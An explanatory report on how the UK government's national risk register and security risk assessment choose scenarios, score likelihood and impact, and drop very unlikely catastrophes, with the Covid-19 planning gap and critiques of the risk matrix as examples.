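# How governments decide whether to plan for very unlikely catastrophes, and why some existential risks are left to outside monitors

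## National risk registers and the terms they use

Many governments keep a risk register, a list of the emergencies they consider serious enough to prepare for at national level, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Most entries are familiar, such as floods, power cuts, disease outbreaks and terrorist attacks. The harder cases are hazards that would be disastrous but are very unlikely, or that nobody understands well enough to estimate reliably.

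An official dealing with one of these risks can recommend a specific plan, which departments write for that hazard alone. The official can instead recommend relying on general capability, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that serve many emergencies with similar consequences. Generators, for example, are useful whether a storm or a cyber attack has cut the power. The cheapest option is monitoring alone, which means tracking the hazard without preparing a response to it.

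Britain's method of assessing such hazards is unusually well documented, partly because a House of Lords committee investigated it during the Covid-19 pandemic and partly because the government has since published much of an assessment it used to keep confidential. Other countries publish comparable assessments. The *Futureproof IE report* (2024) reviews national risk assessment methods, including Canada's.

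### The NSRA, the public register and the Chronic Risks Analysis

The central British document is the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), an internal, classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. It covers deliberate attacks, accidents and natural hazards. The National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version. Officials first gave it the same structure and method as the NSRA in 2023, according to *About the National Risk Register*, by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments. They still withhold a small amount of material for security or commercial reasons. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) adds that some highly sensitive areas of conflict have no individual entry. The government may therefore have assessed a hazard that does not appear in the NRR.

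The Cabinet Office says in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, its press release for the 2026 edition, that the register is a planning tool and not a forecast. Officials score every risk on the same scales, so a planner can compare a flood with a cyber attack and decide which deserves attention sooner. Departments and local responders then use the information to write response plans and build the capability to respond and recover, according to *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's account of reviewing the NSRA's method.

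The list is also deliberately incomplete. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the NSRA's compilers look for a representative range of risks and use it to plan for consequences that many risks share, including mass casualties, contaminated environments and the loss of critical services. A hazard with no entry of its own can therefore still have some cover if its effects resemble those of a listed risk. The list alone is not enough to determine how far that cover extends when the effects are much larger.

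The UK Government covers slow-moving problems in a third document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It groups 26 risks under seven themes, from terrorism and cyber security to biodiversity loss and skills shortages. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, which wrote it together, judged that conventional assessment by probability works less well for systemic problems that never really end, so they left these risks off the register's grid of likelihood and impact. They summarised the current evidence on each risk, used scenarios and workshops to explore how it might develop, and mapped which risks were most likely to interact.

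A risk's inclusion in the Chronic Risks Analysis is weak evidence that anyone has a plan for it. The analysis lists measures against each risk as examples and says they may not represent current policy. However, it does feed into the NSRA and the NRR. Whenever officials update them, the department responsible for a risk must show how chronic risks appear in it, interact with it or make it worse.

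### What the terms mean

An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a flood. A chronic risk is a long-term challenge that gradually damages the economy, society or national security. One example is antimicrobial resistance, the growing ability of microbes to survive the drugs used against them. The government currently classes the effects of artificial intelligence as a chronic risk too. The two categories are not fully separate, because a chronic risk can do much of its harm through acute ones. Drug resistance makes an outbreak of infectious disease more dangerous, and climate change makes severe weather more likely.

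The reasonable worst-case scenario is the worst plausible version of a risk, which planners choose after discounting highly unlikely versions. For a pandemic, the UK Government currently assumes that half the population falls ill. Where officials draw the line between plausible and highly unlikely matters a great deal for rare catastrophes.

"Catastrophic" has a narrower meaning in these documents than in ordinary speech. Assessors score impact from 1 to 5 and call a 5 catastrophic. In the 2026 register, they raised the score for water infrastructure failure to 5 after further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than officials had expected. Such a failure would be terrible for Britain, but life in most of the world would continue as before.

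A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very severe worldwide harm, such as a large nuclear war. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example is an engineered disease that leaves no survivors, or too few to rebuild. The two differ in whether humanity recovers. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors eventually restored what they had lost.

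National registers assess hazards by what they would do to one country, so a hazard that could end civilisation may share a box on the grid with one that would shut down the national electricity supply. Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies, for example, is in the UK's 2026 register because of how it would affect Britain.

The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a committee report on the British system, uses "extreme risk" for high-impact events that would cause widespread damage across society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. It notes that the term has no single accepted definition. Its own definition includes regional and national disasters as well as global ones, and is meant to cover both sudden shocks and slow changes such as the collapse of ice sheets. Most extreme risks under this definition are neither global nor existential.

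### How a pandemic goes through the process

A pandemic is a good example because the government has published its scenario and its scores for likelihood and impact. The government does not rate a pandemic as very unlikely, but the same officials would have to handle a hazard that was.

Each department first scans its own field for risks, and the Department of Health and Social Care covers health. That department then drafts the reasonable worst-case scenario. According to the House of Lords committee's 2021 account, it consults outside experts, its own chief scientific adviser, other departments, the intelligence community and industry while doing so. The current scenario concerns "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet identified. In it, half the population develops symptoms, and health and social care services face much higher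 demand for several years. The government acknowledges that the true percentage could be higher or lower.

Independent experts then challenge the draft scenario. According to the committee, the Cabinet Office convened expert groups to review the scenario before it went back to the department for full assessment. The government now describes panels with members from industry, local bodies, charities and universities, and says it uses them partly to avoid groupthink.

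The department also scores the scenario's likelihood and impact, each out of 5. For a risk without malicious intent, likelihood means the chance that the scenario occurs within five years. The assessors put the pandemic at 5–25%, which is a score of 4. Impact covers seven kinds of harm, including harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy and international order, and the pandemic scores 5. The two scores determine its position on the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact.

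In 2021 the departmental chief scientific advisers checked the completed assessments, and the full set went to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, the deputy national security advisers, and committees of officials and ministers. They signed it off once they were satisfied. Ministers approve the assessment of a risk, but someone else is responsible for judging whether there is a good plan for it.

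Under the lead-department principle, the department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject is also the lead government department for emergencies in it. It leads the preparation, with support from other departments, and its minister answers for the result. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office report on progress with the plan of that name, describes the duty as making sure that "appropriate" arrangements for planning, response and recovery exist, which doesn't specify the form of the preparation. The official's recommendation of a specific plan, general capability or monitoring alone therefore belongs mostly inside the lead department, after the risk has been scored.

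The Cabinet Office had limited power over that choice when the Lords committee looked into it. Its Civil Contingencies Secretariat, which then ran the NSRA, helped departments prepare and played what its director called a "refereeing role" in keeping them engaged. It could not formally audit a department's preparedness or interrogate its plans.

Local responders do much of the remaining work. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, partnerships in which the emergency services, councils, health bodies and others plan together, and the rest of the UK has equivalents. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main responders to assess the risk of emergencies, make plans, warn and inform the public, and share information with each other. Utilities and transport companies have lighter duties, chiefly to cooperate. Each forum turns the national assessment into a Community Risk Register for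 its area. Local priorities vary widely (fuel deliveries to rural communities are a concern in Cumbria, and high-rise buildings in London), but pandemic preparedness ranks high in every area. The government suggests that businesses plan for long staff absences and interruptions to international supply.

### What has changed since 2021

Several parts of this process have changed, but departments still own risks, write scenarios and score them, outside experts still review the work, and the lead-department principle still applies.

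The UK's National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) no longer covers chronic risks. The 2021 assessment included them alongside acute risks, but they fitted awkwardly because a chronic risk such as modern slavery has no single event to describe. Older NSRA guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), told writers to describe an increase or decrease over a set period instead. Officials dropped chronic risks from the assessment completed in autumn 2022 and from the 2023 public register. The government promised a separate process for them, which produced the Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025.

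Assessors now also judge accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. They still judge deliberate attacks over two years, because attackers' intentions and methods change faster. The longer period makes rare hazards less likely to be overlooked. A hazard with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has about a 0.2% chance of happening over two years and 0.5% over five.

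The Lords committee described the NSRA as an assessment that officials produced every two years. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) now calls it a dynamic process, in which officials reassess risks more regularly, and the 2025 register was the first to draw on this process. In principle, this suits poorly understood hazards because officials can consider new evidence without waiting for the next full round. However, the term "dynamic" does not specify how quickly a department must act on that evidence.

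In 2025 the UK government merged its units for long-term resilience and immediate crises to form the COBR Directorate, which is now responsible for the whole resilience system. The directorate is part of the Cabinet Office and is named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, where ministers meet in a crisis. Each expert panel now has an independent chair. Ministers have had a dedicated committee, the National Security Council (Resilience), since July 2024. The government has told the Covid-19 Inquiry that the Cabinet Office and the lead departments have since reworked the oversight of each catastrophic risk.

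The UK's public risk register now gives outsiders far more information than it used to. It listed 38 risks in 2020 and 89 in 2023, according to *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank. The 2026 edition has 95, of which 87 stand alone and 8 are linked scenarios. For that edition, officials added seven risks and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK had come to depend less on Russian gas.

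Before Covid-19, officials based the pandemic scenario on influenza because they assumed that a plan for influenza would overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through the air. They have since replaced that scenario with a more generic one, and the Cabinet Office says its approach now includes all five routes of transmission.

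## How the planning scenario is chosen and its least likely versions dropped

Once a department has identified a hazard, it has to decide which version to plan for. A pandemic could be a mild illness that spreads worldwide, or a disease that kills most of the people who catch it. British officials normally choose a single reasonable worst-case scenario, and the scores and plans that follow depend heavily on that choice.

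### From a hazard to one scenario

The planning scenario lies between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. The House of Lords committee called the choice a subjective judgement, citing evidence from Sir Patrick Vallance, then the Government Chief Scientific Adviser.

According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the Department of Health assumed in its 2011 influenza strategy that half the population would have symptoms and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. For a population of 67 million, that comes to 837,500 deaths. Raising the death rate to 25% would give about 8.4 million deaths. If everyone fell ill and half of them died, the total would be 33.5 million. Each version is worse than the last and presumably less likely, but the arithmetic doesn't show where to stop. Whoever writes the scenario has to judge which version is too unlikely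 to plan for, and then discounts that version and anything more extreme.

Officials have also used a numerical threshold. In the 2014 and 2016 assessments, they left out any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening at least once in the next five years. In 2019 the limit was 1 in 100,000 over the next one to two years. The limits are close when converted to a single year, at about 1 in 100,000 under the older rule and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000 under the 2019 one. The scenario also had to be informative and representative of the risk's consequences.

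The register leaves out hazards that fall below the threshold. It can also include a hazard but leave out its worst versions because they fall below the threshold, and this is easy to miss when the hazard has an entry. According to NSRA guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, departments in 2019 received the scoring spreadsheet only after the scenario was agreed, so the scores describe that scenario rather than the whole hazard. Britain's current pandemic entry, for example, gives a likelihood for disease X but none for a pandemic that leaves too few survivors to rebuild.

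Outside experts could in principle object that a department had stopped too early. The 2019 guidance named ten expert groups, on subjects such as cyber security, natural hazards, human welfare and behavioural science. None specialised in extreme or global risks, though the list was not exhaustive.

### Why officials drop the least likely versions

The Cabinet Office says it drops the least likely versions to keep planning proportionate. A hospital can plan for a given number of extra patients and a given share of its staff off sick, but it can do little to plan for most of its staff dying. Without a cut-off, no plan would ever count as adequate, because a critic could always make the scenario worse by raising the death rate or adding a simultaneous power failure.

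A shared limit also makes hazards easier to compare. If the health department planned for the worst pandemic imaginable while the transport department planned for an ordinary rail crash, the differences between them on the risk matrix would mostly reflect how pessimistic each department's staff were. Departments may have a motive to exploit such differences. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the Lords committee, Sam Hilton reported a concern that departments overplay or underplay particular risks to change their priority. Hilton, then a research affiliate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, drew on twelve interviews with civil servants.

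Some officials also argue that a scenario doesn't have to match the real event. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything that might happen. The system relied on good risk assessment to identify capabilities, which responders would then adapt quickly. The Royal Academy of Engineering found a related assumption in the 2019 NSRA, namely that a country able to handle the reasonable worst case could handle milder, more probable versions.

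Preparing for a severe scenario plausibly also covers a milder one when both are the same kind of event. Mortuary space for 800,000 deaths will be enough for 50,000, but it gives no assurance of coping with 8 million. A government that relies on this argument has to hope that the worst versions are as unlikely as the scenario writer thought.

### What the cut-off removes

Hilton objected that decision-makers should not ignore a severe risk solely because it is improbable, and argued that some risks below the threshold could kill millions of people in the UK and would be relatively cheap to prepare for.

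Suppose that a disease capable of killing 33.5 million people in Britain has a 1 in 200,000 chance of appearing each year. That averages about 168 deaths a year, compared with two for a transport accident that kills 200 people once a century. Under the 2014 and 2016 threshold, officials would have kept the accident and dropped the disease. Average deaths are not the only consideration, since there may be nothing useful to do about the disease, but officials would have dropped it before considering whether there was.

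The cut-off excludes nearly all the scenarios that matter for existential risk. Almost all of the danger that pandemics pose to humanity's survival, for example, comes from versions far worse than disease X, so an assessment that stops at disease X contains very little information about that danger. The cut-off also hides how much worse some hazards can get than others. Two hazards can have equally severe planning scenarios even though one has a physical limit, such as the amount of water in a reservoir, and the other could kill most people alive.

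The threshold also works only if assessors can estimate likelihood well enough to apply it. Hilton pointed out that they may exclude a poorly understood hazard because of an extremely speculative estimate. The result can also depend on how finely they divide the hazard. Suppose ten versions of an engineered disease each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing over five years. Together they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is above the 2016 threshold, but assessors who considered them one at a time would drop all ten. The Royal Academy of Engineering similarly warned that a single scenario can hide the cumulative risk from its many variations, and that a very detailed scenario may be almost impossible in that exact form.

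Officials may also drop versions for reasons other than likelihood. According to Hilton, they chose the influenza scenario partly by what was "reasonable for the NHS to plan for". If they choose other scenarios in the same way, they could drop a version because it would overwhelm the health service, even when it isn't especially unlikely. Hilton also found that the financial crisis scenario in the 2020 register appeared to be 10 times less likely and 10,000 times less damaging than in other government estimates. A cut-off by likelihood can't explain that, because a milder crisis should be more likely than a severe one. However, Hilton inferred the general pattern from a handful of sources, and the government's own definition refers only to discounting highly unlikely versions.

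### The 2017 register and Covid-19

In the 2017 National Risk Register, officials estimated that an influenza pandemic could cause between 20,000 and 750,000 deaths. They estimated up to 100 deaths for emerging infectious diseases, the category that would include a new coronavirus. Covid-19 had already killed more than 100,000 people when Hilton wrote to the Lords committee, at least a thousand times the register's figure. That toll was well within the influenza range, so the government had anticipated a pandemic of roughly this size, but only from influenza.

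The confidential assessments had the same gap. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry compared the scenarios from three of them, in which "casualties" means people who suffer harm short of death:

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 50% (30 million) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
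| 2019 | 820,000 | 50% (32.8 million) | 200 | 2,000 |

None of these assessments had a main scenario for an emerging disease that killed tens of thousands of people.

The assessments contained no estimate for a coronavirus pandemic because they contained no scenario for one, so a wrong estimate of likelihood doesn't fit well as an explanation. The 2014 and 2016 scenarios followed advice from the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens, an expert committee of the Department of Health. In 2013 the committee described an outbreak like SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread in 2002–03, as "likely" and "probable", but said it could not suggest any estimate of likelihood or impact beyond that.

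The numerical threshold would probably not have excluded a coronavirus pandemic either. Two dangerous new coronaviruses, SARS and MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), had appeared in the 15 years before the 2017 register. At that rate, the chance of a coronavirus pandemic would fall below the limit of 1 in 20,000 over five years only if fewer than about 1 in 13,000 new coronaviruses caused one. This is a rough calculation, but two examples could hardly have justified confidence that the proportion was so low.

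The severity estimate was clearly wrong. The Inquiry blamed the Department of Health and Social Care for basing the scenario solely on SARS, which suggested to planners that a new disease would not spread easily enough to cause a pandemic. In the 2019 assessment, officials assumed that health authorities would stop an emerging disease early with basic contact tracing, but they made no allowance for countermeasures against influenza. Because the 2014 and 2016 figures were similar, the Inquiry inferred that officials had made the same assumption about emerging diseases in those years.

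Relying on one scenario for emerging diseases made this mistake much harder to notice. If the department had also written a version in which contact tracing failed, it would have had to ask how far the disease would spread, and it could have identified the risk of a coronavirus pandemic. Instead, officials assumed that influenza was representative of all pandemics. The 2017 influenza entry gave a wide range of deaths, but this didn't solve the problem because the whole range was for influenza. According to the Inquiry, planners consequently gave too little thought to the skills, infrastructure and technology that another disease might require.

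There may have been no national plan even for the small scenario. Between 2008 and 2019, the assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

Some of this criticism benefits from hindsight. The civil servants whom Hilton consulted thought the 2017 estimates were justifiable on the evidence available. Experts in many Western countries had advised that influenza was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and the Inquiry accepts that it still is. But Hilton cited academic papers available in 2017 warning that other pandemics could kill millions. Several witnesses told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation. The Inquiry rejected this because SARS and MERS had made another coronavirus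 outbreak at pandemic scale foreseeable.

The department overlooked a fairly plausible catastrophe because it modelled its scenario on a single past outbreak, so Covid-19 is a poor example of one that officials knowingly dropped as too unlikely. For a catastrophe that has never happened, planners don't have even one past event to use as a model.

### What reviewers recommended and what the government changed

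Criticism of single scenarios is older than Covid-19. Dame Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the UK's response to swine flu in 2010, was uneasy about reasonable worst-case scenarios because people could mistake them for predictions.

In 2021 the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering whether it should keep one scenario per risk or use several, and gave pandemics as an example, according to the Academy's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023). The Academy consulted more than 130 people across government departments, local forums and public bodies. It recommended using the anticipated worst case and several other plausible versions of each risk. It also told officials to question the assumption that a plan for the worst case covers everything milder. For example, the equipment needed for a flood may depend on whether it happens in a city or the countryside, and on whether it lasts for weeks.

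The Royal Academy of Engineering acknowledged that good scenarios take a lot of data and expert time. It also noted that readers may assume the scenarios they see are the only ones that could happen, or that one is more probable than the others. Hammond told the Inquiry that her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" for multiple pandemic scenarios. That objection has some force for an assessment that covered about 130 risks, but much less for the few hazards that could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

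The Inquiry agreed with the Academy that single scenarios were inadequate, but it asked for scenarios "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". The Academy's plausible versions could all be milder than the reasonable worst case, so a department could follow the Academy's advice and still have no scenario for the versions that threaten humanity's survival. The Inquiry also warned the government against choosing scenarios mainly by likelihood.

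Besides adopting the more generic pandemic scenario, the government used the 2023 register to include variations of a scenario when they needed different or additional planning, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review*. However, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience noticed that the supposedly generic pandemic still had 4% of people with symptoms going to hospital and 2.5% dying, both numbers from the 2011 influenza strategy.

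The 2025 and 2026 registers make only limited use of multiple scenarios. In July 2025 the UK Government said it would begin reviewing the NSRA's method late that year, partly to examine how it could refer more prominently to variations and additional scenarios. This commits officials to consider giving other versions more space, but it doesn't require departments to write anything beyond the cut-off. The government had also begun work with the Academy on a pilot to test the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios. The 2026 register includes a few linked scenarios, but its pandemic entry still has only one scored scenario.

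### The choices open to a scenario writer

Planners can use a single scenario, which takes the least work and gives every responder the same numbers to work from. This suits a hazard whose versions differ mainly in size, as long as nobody mistakes the scenario for the worst case.

A range of scenarios is better than a single one when different versions of an emergency need different responses. For a pandemic, the writer could vary how the disease spreads, whether people are infectious before they feel ill, and whether contact tracing works. The Academy suggests matching each scenario with effective responses in a playbook, so that officials can consult it in the first days of an emergency, when they know least. Even a good range will omit the catastrophic version unless the writer deliberately goes beyond the reasonable worst case.

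The remaining option is to write a separate extreme case and keep it off the risk matrix, so that nobody has to invent a likelihood for it. The Academy describes a similar assessment by the consultancy KPMG for an insurer worried about cyber attacks. The analysts modelled predictable threats from past events and brainstormed threats that were logical but had never happened. For severe and unpredictable threats, they looked at the impact and the response. The insurer wanted to know whether a major attack would cost more than its financial reserves. A government could ask how many deaths or absent workers would stop food distribution or the electricity supply, and whether any cheap measure would raise that number.

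A separate extreme case has no score, so it can't easily compete for money with the hazards on the matrix. Officials might read it once and do nothing more. But it would at least record that someone had considered the catastrophic version and decided whether to prepare for it. When a department writes only a reasonable worst case, an outsider can't tell whether the department considered and rejected the extreme version or never considered it.

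## Scoring the likelihood and impact of events without precedent

Assessors can use long records to score the likelihood of a river flood. For a catastrophe that has never happened, they have to estimate the probability some other way, and they can lose much of the information they find when they convert it to a score.

### The current bands and time windows

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) came out on 14 July 2026. Officials still use the likelihood bands from the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), where they also published examples of the impact bands:

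| Score | Likelihood: chance of the scenario in the time window | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1 to 8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9 to 40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41 to 200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201 to 1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The impact bands probably still apply. A moderate score in the 2026 edition means up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, which matches the 2025 figures. Hilton described the same death bands to the House of Lords committee in February 2021.

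Each likelihood band is about five times higher than the one below it. The death bands rise by roughly the same factor, and the cost bands rise by a factor of ten. Officials use these uneven steps to fit very different hazards on one grid.

The register's wording can mislead people who also read intelligence reports. In its 2026 guide, the UK Government calls a 5–25% chance "high", while intelligence analysts call the same range "highly unlikely". Such a chance is high only compared with the other hazards in the register, most of which are improbable.

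Assessors also have to combine seven kinds of harm into one impact score. Sir John Beddington, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, told the House of Lords committee that officials took an average, which he considered meaningless. The government now says the most severe consequences drive the overall score, so it seems to have stopped using a plain average. Both methods would give a 5 to a catastrophe that did extreme damage of every kind.

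In 2019, officials switched from assessing risks over five years to assessing them over two. They have since gone back to five years for everything except deliberate attacks. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in 2021, defended the two-year window to the Lords committee. He said that officials could describe a risk with more nuance over a shorter period, and that they were less certain about its direction over a longer one. Vallance told the same committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer".

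The return to five years multiplies the probability of a rare but steady hazard by about 2.5. Because the likelihood bands are five times apart, this raises the hazard's likelihood score by one point at most.

A five-year window is also still short for a growing hazard. Hilton complained that under the two-year window officials left out risks that were unlikely soon but more likely later, such as those from new technologies. They added disinformation to the register only in 2020, after it had led to attacks on 5G phone equipment. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), a more detailed study of health hazards in England, also looks five years ahead.

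### Toby Ord's estimate on the British scale

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 0.18%, or 0.36% over two years and 0.9% over five.

On the current scale, the one-year figure scores 1 for likelihood, and the two-year and five-year figures both score 2. Over the whole century, the same estimate is a one-in-six chance of losing humanity's future and would score 4, the same as the disease X pandemic over five years. Most people would find a one-in-six chance alarming and a 2 out of 5 fairly reassuring, even though both express the same belief here.

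Ord attributes most of the danger this century to technologies that people are still developing, so his estimate for the next five years could be well below the 0.9% that an even spread would give, and his estimate for later decades could be higher. A department that looked only five years ahead could keep recording a low score while the danger for the century stayed at one in six.

Officials also score hazards one at a time, so they would have to divide Ord's total. He gave about 1 in 10 to artificial intelligence, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 to supervolcanoes (volcanoes capable of the largest eruptions). Spread evenly over a century, these come to about 0.5%, 0.17% and 0.0005% over five years. AI would score 2 for likelihood and engineered pandemics 1. The supervolcano risk would be a tenth of the 2019 entry limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, so it would not qualify.

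These are one person's rough judgements, and they could be far too high. But even if Ord's estimate for AI were 100 times too high, the risk would still be just likely enough to pass that limit.

According to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials also left out hazards they had too little evidence to assess, and marked them for later review. There generally had to be evidence that an accident or natural hazard was likely enough to meet the limit, so a department could omit a catastrophe without believing it was improbable.

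The same guidance also misstated 1 in 100,000 as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million. A department that relied on the percentage would have used a limit 100 times lower than one that relied on the fraction.

### A top impact band with no upper limit

The highest impact band starts at just over 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. Suppose an accident would kill 2,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening within five years, while a disease would kill 60 million people in Britain and has a 0.1% chance. Both fall in the highest band, but multiplying deaths by probability gives 20 expected deaths for the accident and 60,000 for the disease.

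The disease and the accident both score 5 for impact. The disease scores 1 for likelihood, and the accident, at exactly 1%, is on the boundary between 2 and 3. The accident therefore appears closer to the corner of the matrix where readers look for the highest priorities, although the disease has 3,000 times as many expected deaths.

Hilton made the same point with real events. If officials had continued the scale beyond 5 in the same pattern, Covid-19 would have scored 7 or 8 for deaths, and the financial crisis of 2008–09, which cost more than £1 trillion, would have scored about 7. The invented disease would have scored 11.

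In the 2025 register, officials gave "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" a 4 for impact and the failure of the national electricity transmission system a 5. Each score covered one scenario and mainly reflected its effects within Britain, so the 4 wasn't a rating of nuclear war in general. But someone who saw only the risk matrix could reasonably conclude that the government considers a national power cut more serious than a nuclear war between other countries.

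Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson published a fuller version of this criticism in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2023. They invented six risks and plotted them on a grid of likelihood and impact. Three were close together in the highest-priority part of the grid, yet one had 20 times as many expected deaths as another.

Boyd and Wilson then varied the assumptions behind the ranking. They compared a challenging scenario with the worst case, a one-year window with a 50-year one, and giving future harm full weight with discounting it by 3% a year. They also changed the rule for turning the results into priorities. The order of the six risks changed in seven of their eight analyses. An official could therefore alter a country's priorities by changing the assumptions, without learning anything new about the hazards.

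Boyd and Wilson also examined five real national assessments and found few, if any, global catastrophic or existential risks in them. In the Norwegian assessment, officials wrote in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but they never discussed the global consequences. Boyd and Wilson also cite a 2023 report on national risk assessments by Kevin Kohler, who found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had top impact categories that roughly matched Covid-19. When Boyd and Wilson used the Swiss categories in a workshop on how nuclear war would affect a country that wasn't fighting in it, they found even those "seriously inadequate".

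They propose replacing the matrix with a list of risks in order of expected harm, after open agreement on the scenarios, the time window and the discount rate. For the time window, they cite the European Commission, which according to Kohler recommends that national assessments ideally look at least 25 to 35 years ahead.

Expected harm has a weakness too, because it depends on a probability that may be little more than a guess. If the invented disease were 100 times less likely than assumed, its 600 expected deaths would still exceed the accident's 20. If it were 10,000 times less likely, it would have six expected deaths and rank below the accident. For some hazards without precedent, nobody can rule out an error that large.

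Dutch assessors deliberately consider impact and likelihood separately, according to the *National Risk Assessment* (2025) from RIVM, the Netherlands' public health institute. Even when the probability is a guess, an official can then still see how bad the event would be. This depends on an impact scale that goes high enough to distinguish 2,000 deaths from 60 million.

### Where a probability comes from

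British departments estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis. The simplest data is historical frequency, or how often something happened over a known period. Geologists can estimate this for eruptions from traces in rock and ice. Boyd and Wilson put the yearly chance of an eruption in the second-highest size class, such as Mount Tambora's in Indonesia in 1815, at 1 in 625. That is about 0.8% over five years, which would score 2 for likelihood.

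A short record is much less informative. A hazard with a 3.7% annual chance of occurring still has a 1 in 20 chance of not occurring in 80 years. That annual chance amounts to about 17% over five years, so 80 years without an event is compatible with every likelihood score from 1 to 4.

Officials have sometimes left out historical evidence that was available to them. Hilton pointed out that they added volcanic ash to the national assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, even though evidence from the 1700s showed that such an event was very likely. Their pandemic estimates drew on Spanish flu, SARS and Ebola but left out the cholera pandemics of the 1800s and the plague epidemics.

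A longer record doesn't help if conditions have changed. Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, expert witnesses to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), said that new diseases had become more likely to jump from animals to humans in recent decades, partly because of urbanisation and globalisation. In a 2010 paper that Hilton cites, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a further problem with estimating the risk of human extinction. People can only look back on a history that their ancestors survived, so the absence of extinction from that history is weaker evidence that the risk is low than it appears.

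Physical models are useful when scientists understand a hazard well enough to calculate its behaviour, but their results can change sharply. Kohler reports that a new mathematical analysis led Swiss assessors to lower their estimate of the annual chance of a severe solar storm from 1 in 80 in 2015 to 1 in 1,700 in 2020. On the British five-year scale, that change would have lowered the score from 4 to 2. More recent evidence from tree rings suggests that large storms may be more common than scientists had thought.

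For deliberate attacks, British assessors rely on intelligence. They score the intent and capability of potential attackers and the vulnerability of the target, then combine the three scores into a percentage. According to guidance from around 2016, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre agreed the scores for intent and capability, the Centre for Cyber Assessments did so for cyber attacks, and the Centre for the Protection of Critical National Infrastructure usually agreed the scores for vulnerability.

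The probability terms that intelligence analysts use are too coarse for scoring rare events. Their lowest category, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5%, which includes the register's three lowest likelihood scores, so an assessor needs further evidence to choose between a 1 and a 3. Vallance also warned the Lords committee that calculating likelihood differently for attacks and for other hazards could produce "a potentially skewed planning and funding system".

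When records, models and intelligence can't provide an estimate, a government can ask people for their judgement. In structured expert elicitation, an organiser defines the event precisely and asks each specialist privately for a probability and a range. The specialists then compare their reasons and estimate again. Some organisers also ask questions with known answers and give more weight to specialists whose ranges prove reliable. A forecasting panel is similar, but its organisers may choose members for their past accuracy instead of their knowledge of the subject, and they keep scoring the members' forecasts as events unfold.

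#### A supervolcano

Historical frequency works tolerably well for a supervolcano because the geological record is so long. Hilton cites a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for an eruption that could stop food production worldwide, which is almost exactly the 2019 entry limit. Even a small revision by geologists could put the hazard on either side of it. (Ord's figure is ten times lower because he was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, and humanity might recover from such a famine.)

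Physical models can add estimates of how far temperatures and harvests would fall. Expert elicitation helps reconcile different readings of the evidence, but intelligence is of no use.

#### An engineered pandemic

Past outbreaks indicate how often natural diseases spread widely, but they provide little evidence about diseases people might engineer. Epidemic models can estimate how many people would die if a disease were released, but not how likely someone is to release it.

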